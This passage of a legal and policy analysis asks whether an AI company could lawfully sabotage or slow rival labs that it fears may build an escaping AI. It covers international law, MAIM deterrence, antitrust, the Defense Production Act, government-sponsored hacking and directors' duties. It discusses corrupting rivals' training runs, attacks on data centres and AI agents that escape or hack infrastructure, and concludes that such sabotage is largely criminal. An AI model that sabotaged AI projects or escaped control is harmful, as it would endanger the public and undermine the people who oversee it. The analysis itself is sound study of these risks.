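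Two judgments of the International Court of Justice show how the first and last of these work. In 1986 the court found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but was not responsible for the rebels' violations of the laws of war because it did not have effective control of the operations in which they took place. By that standard, a $200 million defence contract would not make A's sabotage an act of the American government. In 1980 the court found that Iran had become responsible for the students who seized the American embassy in Tehran once Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going. If an American president announced that A's attack would continue until C gave in, the United States could become responsible in the same way.

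A state may also be at fault for doing nothing. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by independent experts for a NATO-backed centre in Estonia, concluded that a state must take feasible steps to stop cyber operations on its territory once it knows they are causing serious harm to other countries or will do so. Not all governments accept this as a binding rule. If it were binding, the United States would be in breach if the FBI read A's plans and let them proceed, even if no US official had ordered the operation.

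A state that has suffered an international wrong may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, to make the responsible state stop and repair the damage. Countermeasures must be proportionate and must not involve force, and the injured state should normally first demand that the wrong stop. China could in principle disrupt American computers in response, including A's, if the aim was to make the United States stop the attack. China could not take countermeasures if A had acted entirely alone and the American government had broken no duty. It could still expel diplomats or restrict mineral exports, which are unfriendly acts but within its rights. If A's attack put an essential Chinese interest in grave and imminent danger, China could plead necessity to justify shutting down A's machines itself.

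Under international law, only states may take countermeasures. If C's agents had attacked A first, A could ask the American government to respond but would have no right to retaliate itself.

### Sabotage as deterrence between states

Some strategists expect states to sabotage one another's AI projects and think this could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power will let another pursue superintelligence unopposed, because the rival could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible attacks escalate from espionage to secretly corrupting a training run, openly attacking a data centre's cooling or power, and finally missile strikes. Training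 is unpredictable even without interference, so a victim might mistake the covert attacks for bad luck.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone builds superintelligence (70 percent likely, in his estimate).
2. China then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
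3. America backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent. Delaney collects objections to each step. China might fear a military response, or expect to catch up by stealing American models. There is also no obvious moment to strike, because AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Hendrycks and his co-authors regard deterrence as the default, so Delaney's estimate is much lower than their view implies, but a one-in-four chance is still high enough for A to plan for.

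A company cannot simply take over the state's role in deterrence. Deterrence works only if the other side knows about the threat, and Hendrycks and colleagues want each power's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge. A government can announce such a policy, but an announcement by A's chief executive would be evidence of a criminal conspiracy. The standoff might also end in a bargain. Delaney thinks China might slow its work if the United States did the same. A could promise C that it would stop, but it couldn't promise that B would.

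China might also mistake A's attack for an American one and retaliate against the United States, even if the president had known nothing about it. Neither government would know how far the other meant to go, and A would have started a crisis that it had no diplomats or military forces to control.

The same theory gives little support to a lab-led exit. It predicts that other states will sabotage any project that seems close to unchecked control over AI, and A would need nearly that much control to stop everyone else. A's own data centres would then be among the first targets. Hendrycks and colleagues do not discuss companies as saboteurs. They say that voluntary industry pauses cannot change the security competition between states, and would probably say the same of one company's campaign.

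### Whether American antitrust law protects C

A foreign AI developer's nationality does not stop it from suing a rival under the Sherman Act, because the statute counts companies formed under foreign law as persons. But the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 limits such suits. Except for imports, it excludes foreign commerce from the Sherman Act unless the conduct has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on American commerce, and that effect gives rise to the plaintiff's claim.

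The Supreme Court applied the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act in F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran (2004), a case about a worldwide cartel of vitamin makers. Buyers in countries such as Ecuador and Ukraine sued in America over the high prices they had paid at home. The Court held that they could not sue there if their foreign losses were independent of the cartel's effects in the United States. It did not want American treble damages to override other countries' decisions about how to regulate their own markets.

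Suppose A's sabotage costs C $200 million in profit from American customers and $3 billion in China. If C could prove an antitrust violation, it could recover triple the American loss, or $600 million. It would have to seek recovery for the Chinese loss under Chinese law. American trebling, if it applied to that loss, would add another $9 billion.

Proving the violation would be harder for C than for B. C makes 1 percent of American sales, so A would argue that removing it hardly changed the market. But C may be more important than its revenue implies. If it publishes open-weight models, they would hold down A's prices while earning C almost nothing. American customers who paid more after the models stopped improving could sue for their own losses, and Empagran would not block their claims.

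C would get even less help if A persuaded an American chipmaker to stop exporting to C. The 1982 act leaves the Sherman Act in force for conduct that harms American exporters, but only for injuries to their export business. A competing chip seller that A had also pressured could sue for such an injury, but C, as the foreign customer, would usually have to complain to Chinese regulators.

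## Acting under government direction

The Neutrality Act does not apply to officials who are doing their jobs, and other laws are also more lenient toward the government's agents than toward private attackers. Company A might therefore ask the government to approve its plan to stop B or C, or offer to carry it out on the government's behalf. The law protects some companies that act this way, but each protection has conditions that goodwill from the White House does not meet.

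### Encouragement from officials

In 1935 and 1936, major oil companies in the American Midwest bought surplus gasoline from small refiners to keep prices from falling. Federal officials had supported similar efforts under the National Industrial Recovery Act, a Depression-era law that exempted industry codes from antitrust law once the president approved them. The Supreme Court struck down the code system in May 1935, but the companies kept buying. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), they argued that officials had known about the purchases and approved of them. The Court upheld their antitrust convictions. It accepted that officials might have "winked at" the scheme, but held that this gave the companies no immunity because they had not obtained it in the way Congress required.

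Subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue companies A and B if government officials hosted their talks about slowing AI development. Holland & Knight reports that Amodei has suggested government mediation as an alternative to a waiver. Even a waiver would protect the companies only if Congress had given someone the power to grant it.

### When an official approves a crime

In September 1971 Bernard Barker and Eugenio Martinez broke into a psychiatrist's office in Beverly Hills to look for files on Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers. Howard Hunt, who worked at the White House and had once been Barker's superior at the CIA, recruited them and told them that national security was at stake. The next year both men took part in the Watergate burglary. They pleaded guilty to it, and in 1975 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let them withdraw their pleas.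 In 1976 the same court voted two to one to overturn their convictions for the earlier break-in, because they might reasonably have believed that Hunt had the authority he claimed. John Ehrlichman, the presidential adviser who had approved the operation, lost his appeal and served 18 months in prison.

Later courts have mostly declined to follow the decision that freed the two burglars. Under the public authority defence, defendants usually have to show that the official actually had the power to authorize the act. In 1989 an appeals court upheld the convictions of two Special Forces soldiers who had sold stolen military explosives and claimed they thought they were working for the CIA. An FBI official who asked A to delete B's model would not have that power, because no statute lets the FBI destroy a lawful business's property in this way.

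Even a president's approval might not protect A from liability. In Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. He presumably could not have authorized a competing steel company to seize them either. The Court's 2024 decision on presidential immunity would not help A's engineers, since it protects former presidents and not the people who carry out their wishes.

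A would have a slightly better argument if an official had told it that its plan was legal. In Cox v. Louisiana (1965), the Supreme Court overturned a protest leader's conviction for demonstrating near a courthouse because the police chief of Baton Rouge had let the protesters gather across the street from it. But the defendant's reliance on the official must be reasonable. A has a large legal department, so a jury would find it hard to believe that A trusted a presidential aide who said that hacking a competitor was lawful.

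### Orders and agreements under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers much stronger protection. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes the three parts still in force. The president can require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other work, pay them to expand production, and establish voluntary agreements with industry.

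A company that obeys an order under the act is not liable for damages or penalties that result from obeying it, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Suppose the president orders data-centre operators to put military work first, and one of them breaks its two-year contract with B to comply. B could still lose $600 million, as in the earlier example, but the operator would owe it nothing. A could lobby for such an order, though the act gives the president no clear power to forbid B from training a model.

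Courts have sometimes read this protection generously. McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines in the 1960s, partly because the government wanted priority for Vietnam War production. In 1976 an appeals court overturned a $24.5 million judgment against the manufacturer, even though officials had applied much of their pressure informally. That decision is more lenient than Socony-Vacuum, but it concerned late deliveries, and A could not easily apply it to an attack on a competitor. The protection is also only a defence to raise in court, so a company that settles may not be reimbursed. In 1996 the Supreme Court refused to make the government repay two manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide used in Vietnam, for their settlement with sick veterans.

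A voluntary agreement under the act would protect a slowdown better than any other existing law, but the government has to initiate it. The main steps are:

1. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or its preparedness programs.
2. Officials write rules for the talks after consulting the Attorney General and the chair of the FTC. They give public notice of the meetings, attend them and keep a record.
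3. The Attorney General finds in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose.
4. The government actively supervises the companies while they carry out the agreement, which ends after five years unless officials renew it.

Companies that keep to the terms then have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including the $1.44 billion claim in the subscriber example. A company loses this defence if its purpose was to violate antitrust law. The Conference Board, a business research group, notes that the agreements can also cover conduct that would otherwise break contract law.

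The procedure is slow for an emergency. In 2020 the government took about five months to put such an agreement into effect for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. A would also have to persuade officials to restrict production under a law about expanding it. They could reason that the act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, which escaped AI agents might attack. A court might accept that argument, but no one has tried it. B could still refuse to join, and the agreement would give A no power to force B to.

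The protections in the Defense Production Act that matter most to A do not expire. Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the sections on liability and voluntary agreements among the permanent ones. Most of the act is temporary, and that part lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A stopgap law that the president signed on 2 September 2026 extended various expiring programs (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). The draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December, and the president invoked the act on 22 October to support oil production (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). If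 Congress let the temporary part lapse again, the president could still sponsor a voluntary agreement but could not issue new priority orders.

### Hacking on the government's behalf

The CFAA does not prohibit lawfully authorized investigative, protective or intelligence activity by American law enforcement or intelligence agencies. This exception has no expiry date. It does not mention private companies, so A would have to show that its hacking was really an agency's activity. The activity must also be lawful, which for a computer in the United States would usually mean a warrant.

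In August 2026 the president set up a program that relies on this reasoning. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) directs the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security to hire vetted American companies to spy on foreign cybercriminals and disrupt their systems. Each company needs a contract, and officials must approve every operation in writing in advance. The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million. A company that finds it has hit an American's computer by mistake must stop and report it. The two officials who run the program may not approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

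WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the program as contractor support for government operations and says that it does not appear to authorize companies to "hack back" independently. Much depends on detailed guidance, which was due by 11 October.

B could not be a target because it is American and the program covers only foreign criminal groups. C's case is less clear. The White House memorandum defines a target as any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against American interests and is not part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction. Officials are to assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. If C copied A's models through thousands of fake accounts, A could propose C as a target and argue that the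 copying was a crime. That would be a weak theory for prosecutors, since Van Buren left open whether breaking a written rule about access is a crime. Officials might also hesitate to treat one of China's leading technology companies like a ransomware gang. Still, the memorandum's definition is broader than it needs to be to cover ordinary criminals.

Some critics see the program as a return to letters of marque, the licences under which private ships, called privateers, once attacked enemy shipping in wartime. Without a licence, such attacks were piracy. The Constitution gives Congress the power to issue these letters, and the United States last did so in the War of 1812. In March 2026 officials denied that they were considering cyber letters of marque or letting companies carry out cyberattacks for the government, according to The Record's *White House pours cold water on cyber 'letters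 of marque' speculation*. Five months later the president authorized companies to carry out such attacks. An expert quoted by Defense One (2026) admits that the comparison is imperfect without Congress's involvement but calls the program privateering. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, argues that the memorandum recreates the licence, the rules and the bond by presidential direction.

A real letter of marque would give A a firmer basis, because Congress would have authorized the attack. One House bill would have let the president commission private actors against cybercriminals, but no proposal would license a company to attack a law-abiding competitor.

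American authorization would do little to protect A in a foreign court. WilmerHale notes that the UK Supreme Court recently allowed people in Britain to sue Bahrain over alleged hacking, rejecting its claim of state immunity. If the US government could be sued in Britain for attacking a computer there, A could hardly expect better treatment. Government control would also make the United States responsible for the attack under international law.

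### When a contractor shares the government's protection

Someone harmed by a government operation may sue the contractor that carried it out. In Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction (1940), a company's work on the Missouri River for the federal government had washed away part of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because Congress had validly authorized the work and the company had done only what the government wanted.

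A contractor loses this protection when it departs from its instructions. In Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez (2016), the Navy had hired an advertising agency to send recruiting text messages to young people who had agreed to receive them. The messages also went to people who had not agreed, and one of them sued under a federal law against unwanted texts. The Supreme Court refused to protect the agency because it had allegedly broken both the law and the Navy's instructions. If the FBI told A to disconnect C's cluster and A's engineers also deleted the model weights, A would not be protected for the deletion.

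In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026) that a contractor denied this protection cannot appeal before trial, because Yearsley gives it a defence to liability and not a right to avoid being sued. GEO runs a private immigration detention centre in Colorado, where detainees sued over a policy that required them to clean. The trial judge had found that the policy went beyond the government's standards, according to Law360's *High Court Says GEO Group Can't Appeal Immunity Ruling*. Under this ruling, A would have to hand over documents and perhaps go through a whole trial before an appeals court considered whether the government's authorization protected it.

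The other main contractor defence covers equipment. In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash at sea, and his father blamed the design of the escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier escapes liability for a design if three conditions hold:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

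A would struggle to meet the first condition if it supplied an AI agent to attack C's cluster, because nobody can specify an agent's behaviour as precisely as the shape of a hatch. If the agent spread to a hospital, A would have to show that officials had approved the relevant design and knew the risk. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) suggests that before companies take on hazardous cyber work, they may need clearer guidance on how contractor protections apply to it.

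### Supervision by a state government

A state can protect companies from federal antitrust law by regulating them itself. In Parker v. Brown (1943), a raisin grower challenged a California program that let growers sell only 30 percent of their crop freely and required them to put the rest into pools it controlled. The program was meant to raise prices, and private companies that agreed to do the same would have committed a crime. The Supreme Court allowed the program because Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to restrain the states.

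The Court limited this protection in California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum (1980). California required wine producers to set resale prices and punished wholesalers who sold for less, but no official reviewed whether the prices were reasonable. The Court called this a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price fixing. Since then, private companies claiming the protection have had to show that the state clearly intended to replace competition and actively supervised what they did.

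California could pass a law limiting the growth of training runs and appoint officials to approve each company's plans. Rival developers A and B could comply without violating the Sherman Act. They would not be protected if they wrote the limits themselves and a state office merely filed them, or if their own executives ran a state board without state supervision. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, had no protection when it ordered teeth-whitening businesses run by non-dentists to close, because the state did not supervise it. An AI safety board controlled by A that ordered B to stop training would also lack protection without state supervision.

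State protection covers only antitrust law, so a California official could not authorize A to damage B's computers. A state limit would also do little to restrain C.

### Immunity after the fact

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush authorized the National Security Agency to monitor certain communications without the usual court orders. Telephone companies helped, relying on written government assurances that the program was lawful. The chief executive of one company, Qwest, refused to take part because he doubted its legality. After the press revealed the program, customers filed dozens of lawsuits against the companies that had cooperated.

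In July 2008, Congress passed a law requiring courts to dismiss lawsuits against the companies if the Attorney General certified that they had acted under a court order, a lawful government request, or the president's program with written confirmation that the program was legal. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law in 2011. The law protected companies against private suits and state investigations, but it did not create a general immunity for helping the government, and its provision on the president's program covered only September 2001 to January 2007.

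The precedent shows that Congress may protect a company retroactively, but A's position would be weaker than that of the telephone companies. They had handed over data at the government's written request, and they still spent more than two years in court before Congress acted. A would have acted on its own judgment and hurt a competitor whose investors, staff and customers could also lobby Congress. Its executives would be taking the risk that a future Congress disagreed with them.

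### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement on advanced AI, officially titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The controls should also keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. The companies will meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

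Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and was described as "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single way of testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

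The president's signature does not turn the accord into a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act. That would require a finding of a threat to the national defence, a written finding by the Attorney General and active supervision, none of which the accord appears to provide. There is no state supervision either, so the companies have no more protection than the oil companies had in Socony-Vacuum.

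As written, the accord carries little antitrust risk, since each company can hire an auditor without restricting what it sells. The regular meetings are riskier. If A and B used them to agree on a maximum size for training runs, subscribers could sue, and the president's signature would not protect the companies. Nvidia, which supplies most of the advanced chips for AI, is also part of the group, and a promise by it to withhold chips from a company that failed the group's standards would look much like the dressmakers' boycott.

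The accord gives A one modest way to put pressure on B. If B signed and then quietly skipped its audits, the FTC or a state attorney general could treat its public promise as deceptive. A could report the breach but could not enforce the promise, which does not require B to stop developing AI.

### What the government did to Anthropic

Twice in 2026 the federal government used its own powers to restrict a leading lab. In February the administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon, as CNA reported. Anthropic had refused to drop limits on the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk under procurement laws that Congress had written mainly to keep sabotaged equipment out of government systems. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California provisionally blocked the measures in March, but an appeals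 court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation. These laws govern what the government and its contractors buy. If the government used them against B, B could lose its military contracts, but the laws could not stop it from training a model.

The June order went much further. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways of bypassing the models' safeguards. Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut off both models for everyone,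 as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. By the end of June the department had allowed certain trusted partners access.

The legal basis is open to dispute. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government did not publish the order, which Anthropic said cited "national security authorities". Export law plainly covers sending sensitive technology abroad, but Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called its use against mere access to a model unprecedented. A company also has few ways to challenge such an order, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law that ordinarily lets courts review federal agencies' decisions. It could still argue that the department had exceeded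 its powers or violated the Constitution.

A could lawfully send the Commerce Department evidence about B and ask for the same treatment. B could keep training its unfinished model under a licence requirement, but it would have to keep its foreign researchers off the project until it obtained licences for them. If half of B's team were foreign nationals, the letter could slow the work within a day, without a hearing. A's only legal risk would come from giving the department false information. The department could send A the same letter, since A's models are at least as capable as B's.

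## What directors may authorize

An official order would make the decision for Company A in only a few situations. In the others, A's board of directors would have to approve a plan to stop Company B, or answer for one that its staff carried out. Lawyers at Holland & Knight list directors' duties among the legal risks of an agreement to slow down. Anthropic, OpenAI and most other large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law governs those duties wherever the company does business. This section assumes that A is a Delaware company too.

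### Care, loyalty and business judgment

Directors owe the company two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its stockholders, not for themselves. Under the business judgment rule, if directors have met both duties, a Delaware judge will not ask whether their decision was wise.

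Delaware's business judgment rule protects decisions that look bad for profits. In 1968 an Illinois appeals court, applying much the same rule, rejected the claim of a Chicago Cubs stockholder who had sued because the team's owner refused to install lights and schedule night games, though every other major-league team had done so. The owner thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the effect on the neighbourhood. Directors lose the protection if they decide carelessly. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Trans Union, a railway-car leasing company, because they had approved its sale after a two-hour meeting without seeing the contract.

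### Knowingly breaking the law

The business judgment rule does not cover a deliberate decision to break the law. In Metro Communication v. Advanced Mobilecomm (2004), a dispute over alleged bribes in Brazil, Delaware's Court of Chancery said that managers may not choose to run a company illegally, even if they expect the company to profit. The same court considered the issue in 2011, after an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine killed 29 workers and stockholders accused the directors of tolerating managers who broke safety rules to save money. The judge took the accusation seriously, writing that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," but refused to block the sale of the company.

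The legal scholars Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1982 that managers should violate some regulatory laws when doing so is profitable, because a fine is only the price of the violation. Delaware law has not accepted this argument. The argument also might not cover wrecking a competitor's computers, because Easterbrook and Fischel excluded violence and other acts that people think wrong in themselves.

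These cases concerned companies seeking profit, whereas A's directors would want to save lives. No Delaware court seems to have considered that motive, but the rule is unlikely to allow an exception for it. In 2006 the state's Supreme Court listed intent to violate the law as an example of bad faith and did not exempt good causes. Delaware also lets people form companies only for lawful purposes.

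Directors may still take legal risks. If the legality of an audited pause is unclear and they conclude after careful advice that it is probably lawful, they haven't knowingly broken the law, even if a court later disagrees. They may also decide to break a contract and pay damages.

Directors can also be liable for what they ignore. The health-care company Caremark had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors, and in 1996 the Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting lawbreaking to them. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this standard in Stone v. Ritter (2006), a case about a bank that had paid $50 million for failing to report suspicious transactions. Directors breach their duty of loyalty if they set up no reporting system or consciously ignore its warnings. The bank's directors won because they had set up a reasonable system,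 even though it failed.

A's directors would therefore probably not be liable if a few researchers secretly attacked B. But they would be in serious legal trouble if a security manager had told them about the plan and they had kept quiet because they hoped it would work.

### Who pays

Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies' charters do. A charter cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of law. If A had to pay B $400 million for sabotaging a training run and then had to pay an $800 million criminal fine, stockholders could sue in A's name to make the directors who approved the sabotage repay the $1.2 billion.

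A could not easily reimburse its directors. It may cover a director's liabilities only if the director acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. It can pay directors' legal fees while a case is pending if they promise to repay the money should they turn out not to qualify. Delaware also lets a company buy insurance against liabilities it could not cover itself. But the usual policy excludes deliberate crimes once a court has finally established them, and California law does not let insurers pay for a wilful act.

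### Whether a public purpose changes the answer

The directors of an ordinary company must be able to connect their decisions to the company's value. In 2010 the Court of Chancery struck down Craigslist's takeover defence because its founders wanted to preserve the site as a community service rather than to benefit its stockholders. In 2024 the court dismissed a claim that Meta's directors should consider the harm Meta does to other companies its stockholders own. A's directors could still defend caution, since a catastrophe would destroy A as well, but they should not describe a pause as a pure sacrifice.

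A public benefit corporation gives its board more freedom than an ordinary corporation does. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, the company's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public purpose, which is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". A board with this purpose could spend billions on safety work that never earns a return. It could not authorize hacking, because a public benefit corporation is still formed for lawful business.

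Few people can enforce the balancing duty. The statute gives the public no right to sue, so neither B nor the people whom a model might kill could sue to enforce it. Stockholders can sue if together they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Informed directors with no conflict of interest satisfy the duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved their decision. Even if they fail, they will not normally owe damages, though a court could order the company to change course. No court appears to have found a board in breach of this duty.

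Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Public benefit corporations that are already publicly traded, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller than Anthropic.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's extra safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The company told investors that the trust will generally elect a majority of its board, but La Nación describes a more limited power. The trust chooses three of the seven directors and the stockholders choose another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a committee the founders are likely to control. The seven founders also hold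 a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most stockholder questions, so they can choose the stockholders' three directors.

If the trustees wanted a long pause and the founders did not, the trustees might have only three votes they could count on. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, notes that the trust cannot make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The structure better protects a pause that the founders want, because outside investors can't vote them down.

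### OpenAI's foundation

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court to block the change. They agreed not to object after OpenAI made a series of promises, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out:

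- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
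- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission. A San Francisco court decides disputes over the memorandum.

The second promise goes further than Anthropic's duty to balance. If A had made it, a stockholder could not complain that the board ignored $20 billion in lost sales when it delayed a model for safety. The memorandum explicitly lets the committee halt releases, but is less clear about whether the committee could stop a training run. Neither power extends beyond OpenAI, and the mission does not authorize the directors to break the law.

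Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The two boards can also share most of their members, since the agreement requires only two of the foundation's directors to stay off the company's board.

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. No such official enforces Anthropic's purpose. It is unclear whether a private donor could also enforce OpenAI's mission. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, tried to do so by suing over its change into a profit-making business. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises, according to Fortune (2026). The jury's role was advisory,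 but the judge accepted its finding (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)), and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. At the offer price of $83, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, counting only the shares already issued, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Before the listing, investors needed 2 percent of the company, or about $22 billion of shares, to sue over the balancing duty. Afterwards, they needed only about 24,000 shares, worth about $2 million at the offer price. A hedge fund that opposed a pause could buy that many in a morning, but it would still have to show that no sensible person would have approved the decision.

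A company that sells shares to the public is also liable for important misstatements in its prospectus, even honest ones, and its directors have to show that they checked the facts. If A's board planned a year's pause and sold shares without disclosing it, buyers could sue. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Investors who bought after that would find it hard to claim that a pause surprised them.

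Other parts of the filing could hurt a board that paused. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic tells investors that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, it will not slow down alone, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve its own AI. A stockholder's lawyer would quote both points. The board's lawyers would prefer to quote a passage Anthropic added in November, which warned that the company "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which could trigger extra precautions (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

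Money would limit how long the pause could last. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and then raised about $105 billion more. That would cover more than three years of payments at the first year's rate, even with no revenue, and the company could keep selling its existing models during the pause. A much longer pause could also put the directors at risk, because creditors of an insolvent Delaware company can sue its directors in the company's name.

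A pause would probably lower A's share price and attract buyers who wanted to restart training. A public benefit corporation could turn them away more easily than an ordinary corporation could. Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. In his view, the offer was so high that the directors' duties would have forced them to accept it even if they had distrusted Musk. This may overstate their duties, since Delaware boards can often refuse an offer if they have not decided to sell.

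### Three motions before A's board

Suppose A is a public benefit corporation with a purpose like Anthropic's and plans to list its shares in three months. Its seven directors have only the weak evidence described earlier, which implies a 10 percent chance that B's system will escape in about ten months. They vote on three motions.

**Sabotage B.** Four directors vote to have engineers corrupt B's training run, and three vote against. The four have knowingly authorized a crime, so they lose the business judgment rule, the charter's protection from damages and probably their insurance, and they could go to prison. The other three should have their votes recorded, but that may not be enough, because stockholders could accuse them of consciously ignoring a planned crime if they do nothing more. They should tell A's lawyers, try to stop the engineers and, if that fails, go to the authorities.

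Stronger evidence would help the majority somewhat. Delaware lets directors rely in good faith on expert advice, so if B's system were hours from escaping and A's lawyers advised in writing that the necessity defence would excuse a brief disconnection, the directors could argue that they had not knowingly broken the law. No careful lawyer would give that advice on the weak evidence.

If A paused alone, it would stop training larger models for a year. If a third of its American customers left, its American revenue would fall from $60 billion to $40 billion. Running its models would cost $16 billion instead of $24 billion, but contracts for the computers it trains on might still cost $30 billion, which would turn a $6 billion profit into a $6 billion loss.

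The directors could lawfully accept that loss, even if B never slowed down. They should read the test results, ask for an estimate of the cost, consider a shorter pause and set a date to review the decision. They could defend a refusal to release a finished model in the same way. The minutes should explain how the pause serves A's purpose and how it benefits stockholders, for example by avoiding liability for an accident. A's prospectus would have to disclose the pause, which could lower the price of its shares or delay the listing. A permanent halt would be harder to justify, since a purpose like Anthropic's includes developing AI as well as being responsible about it.

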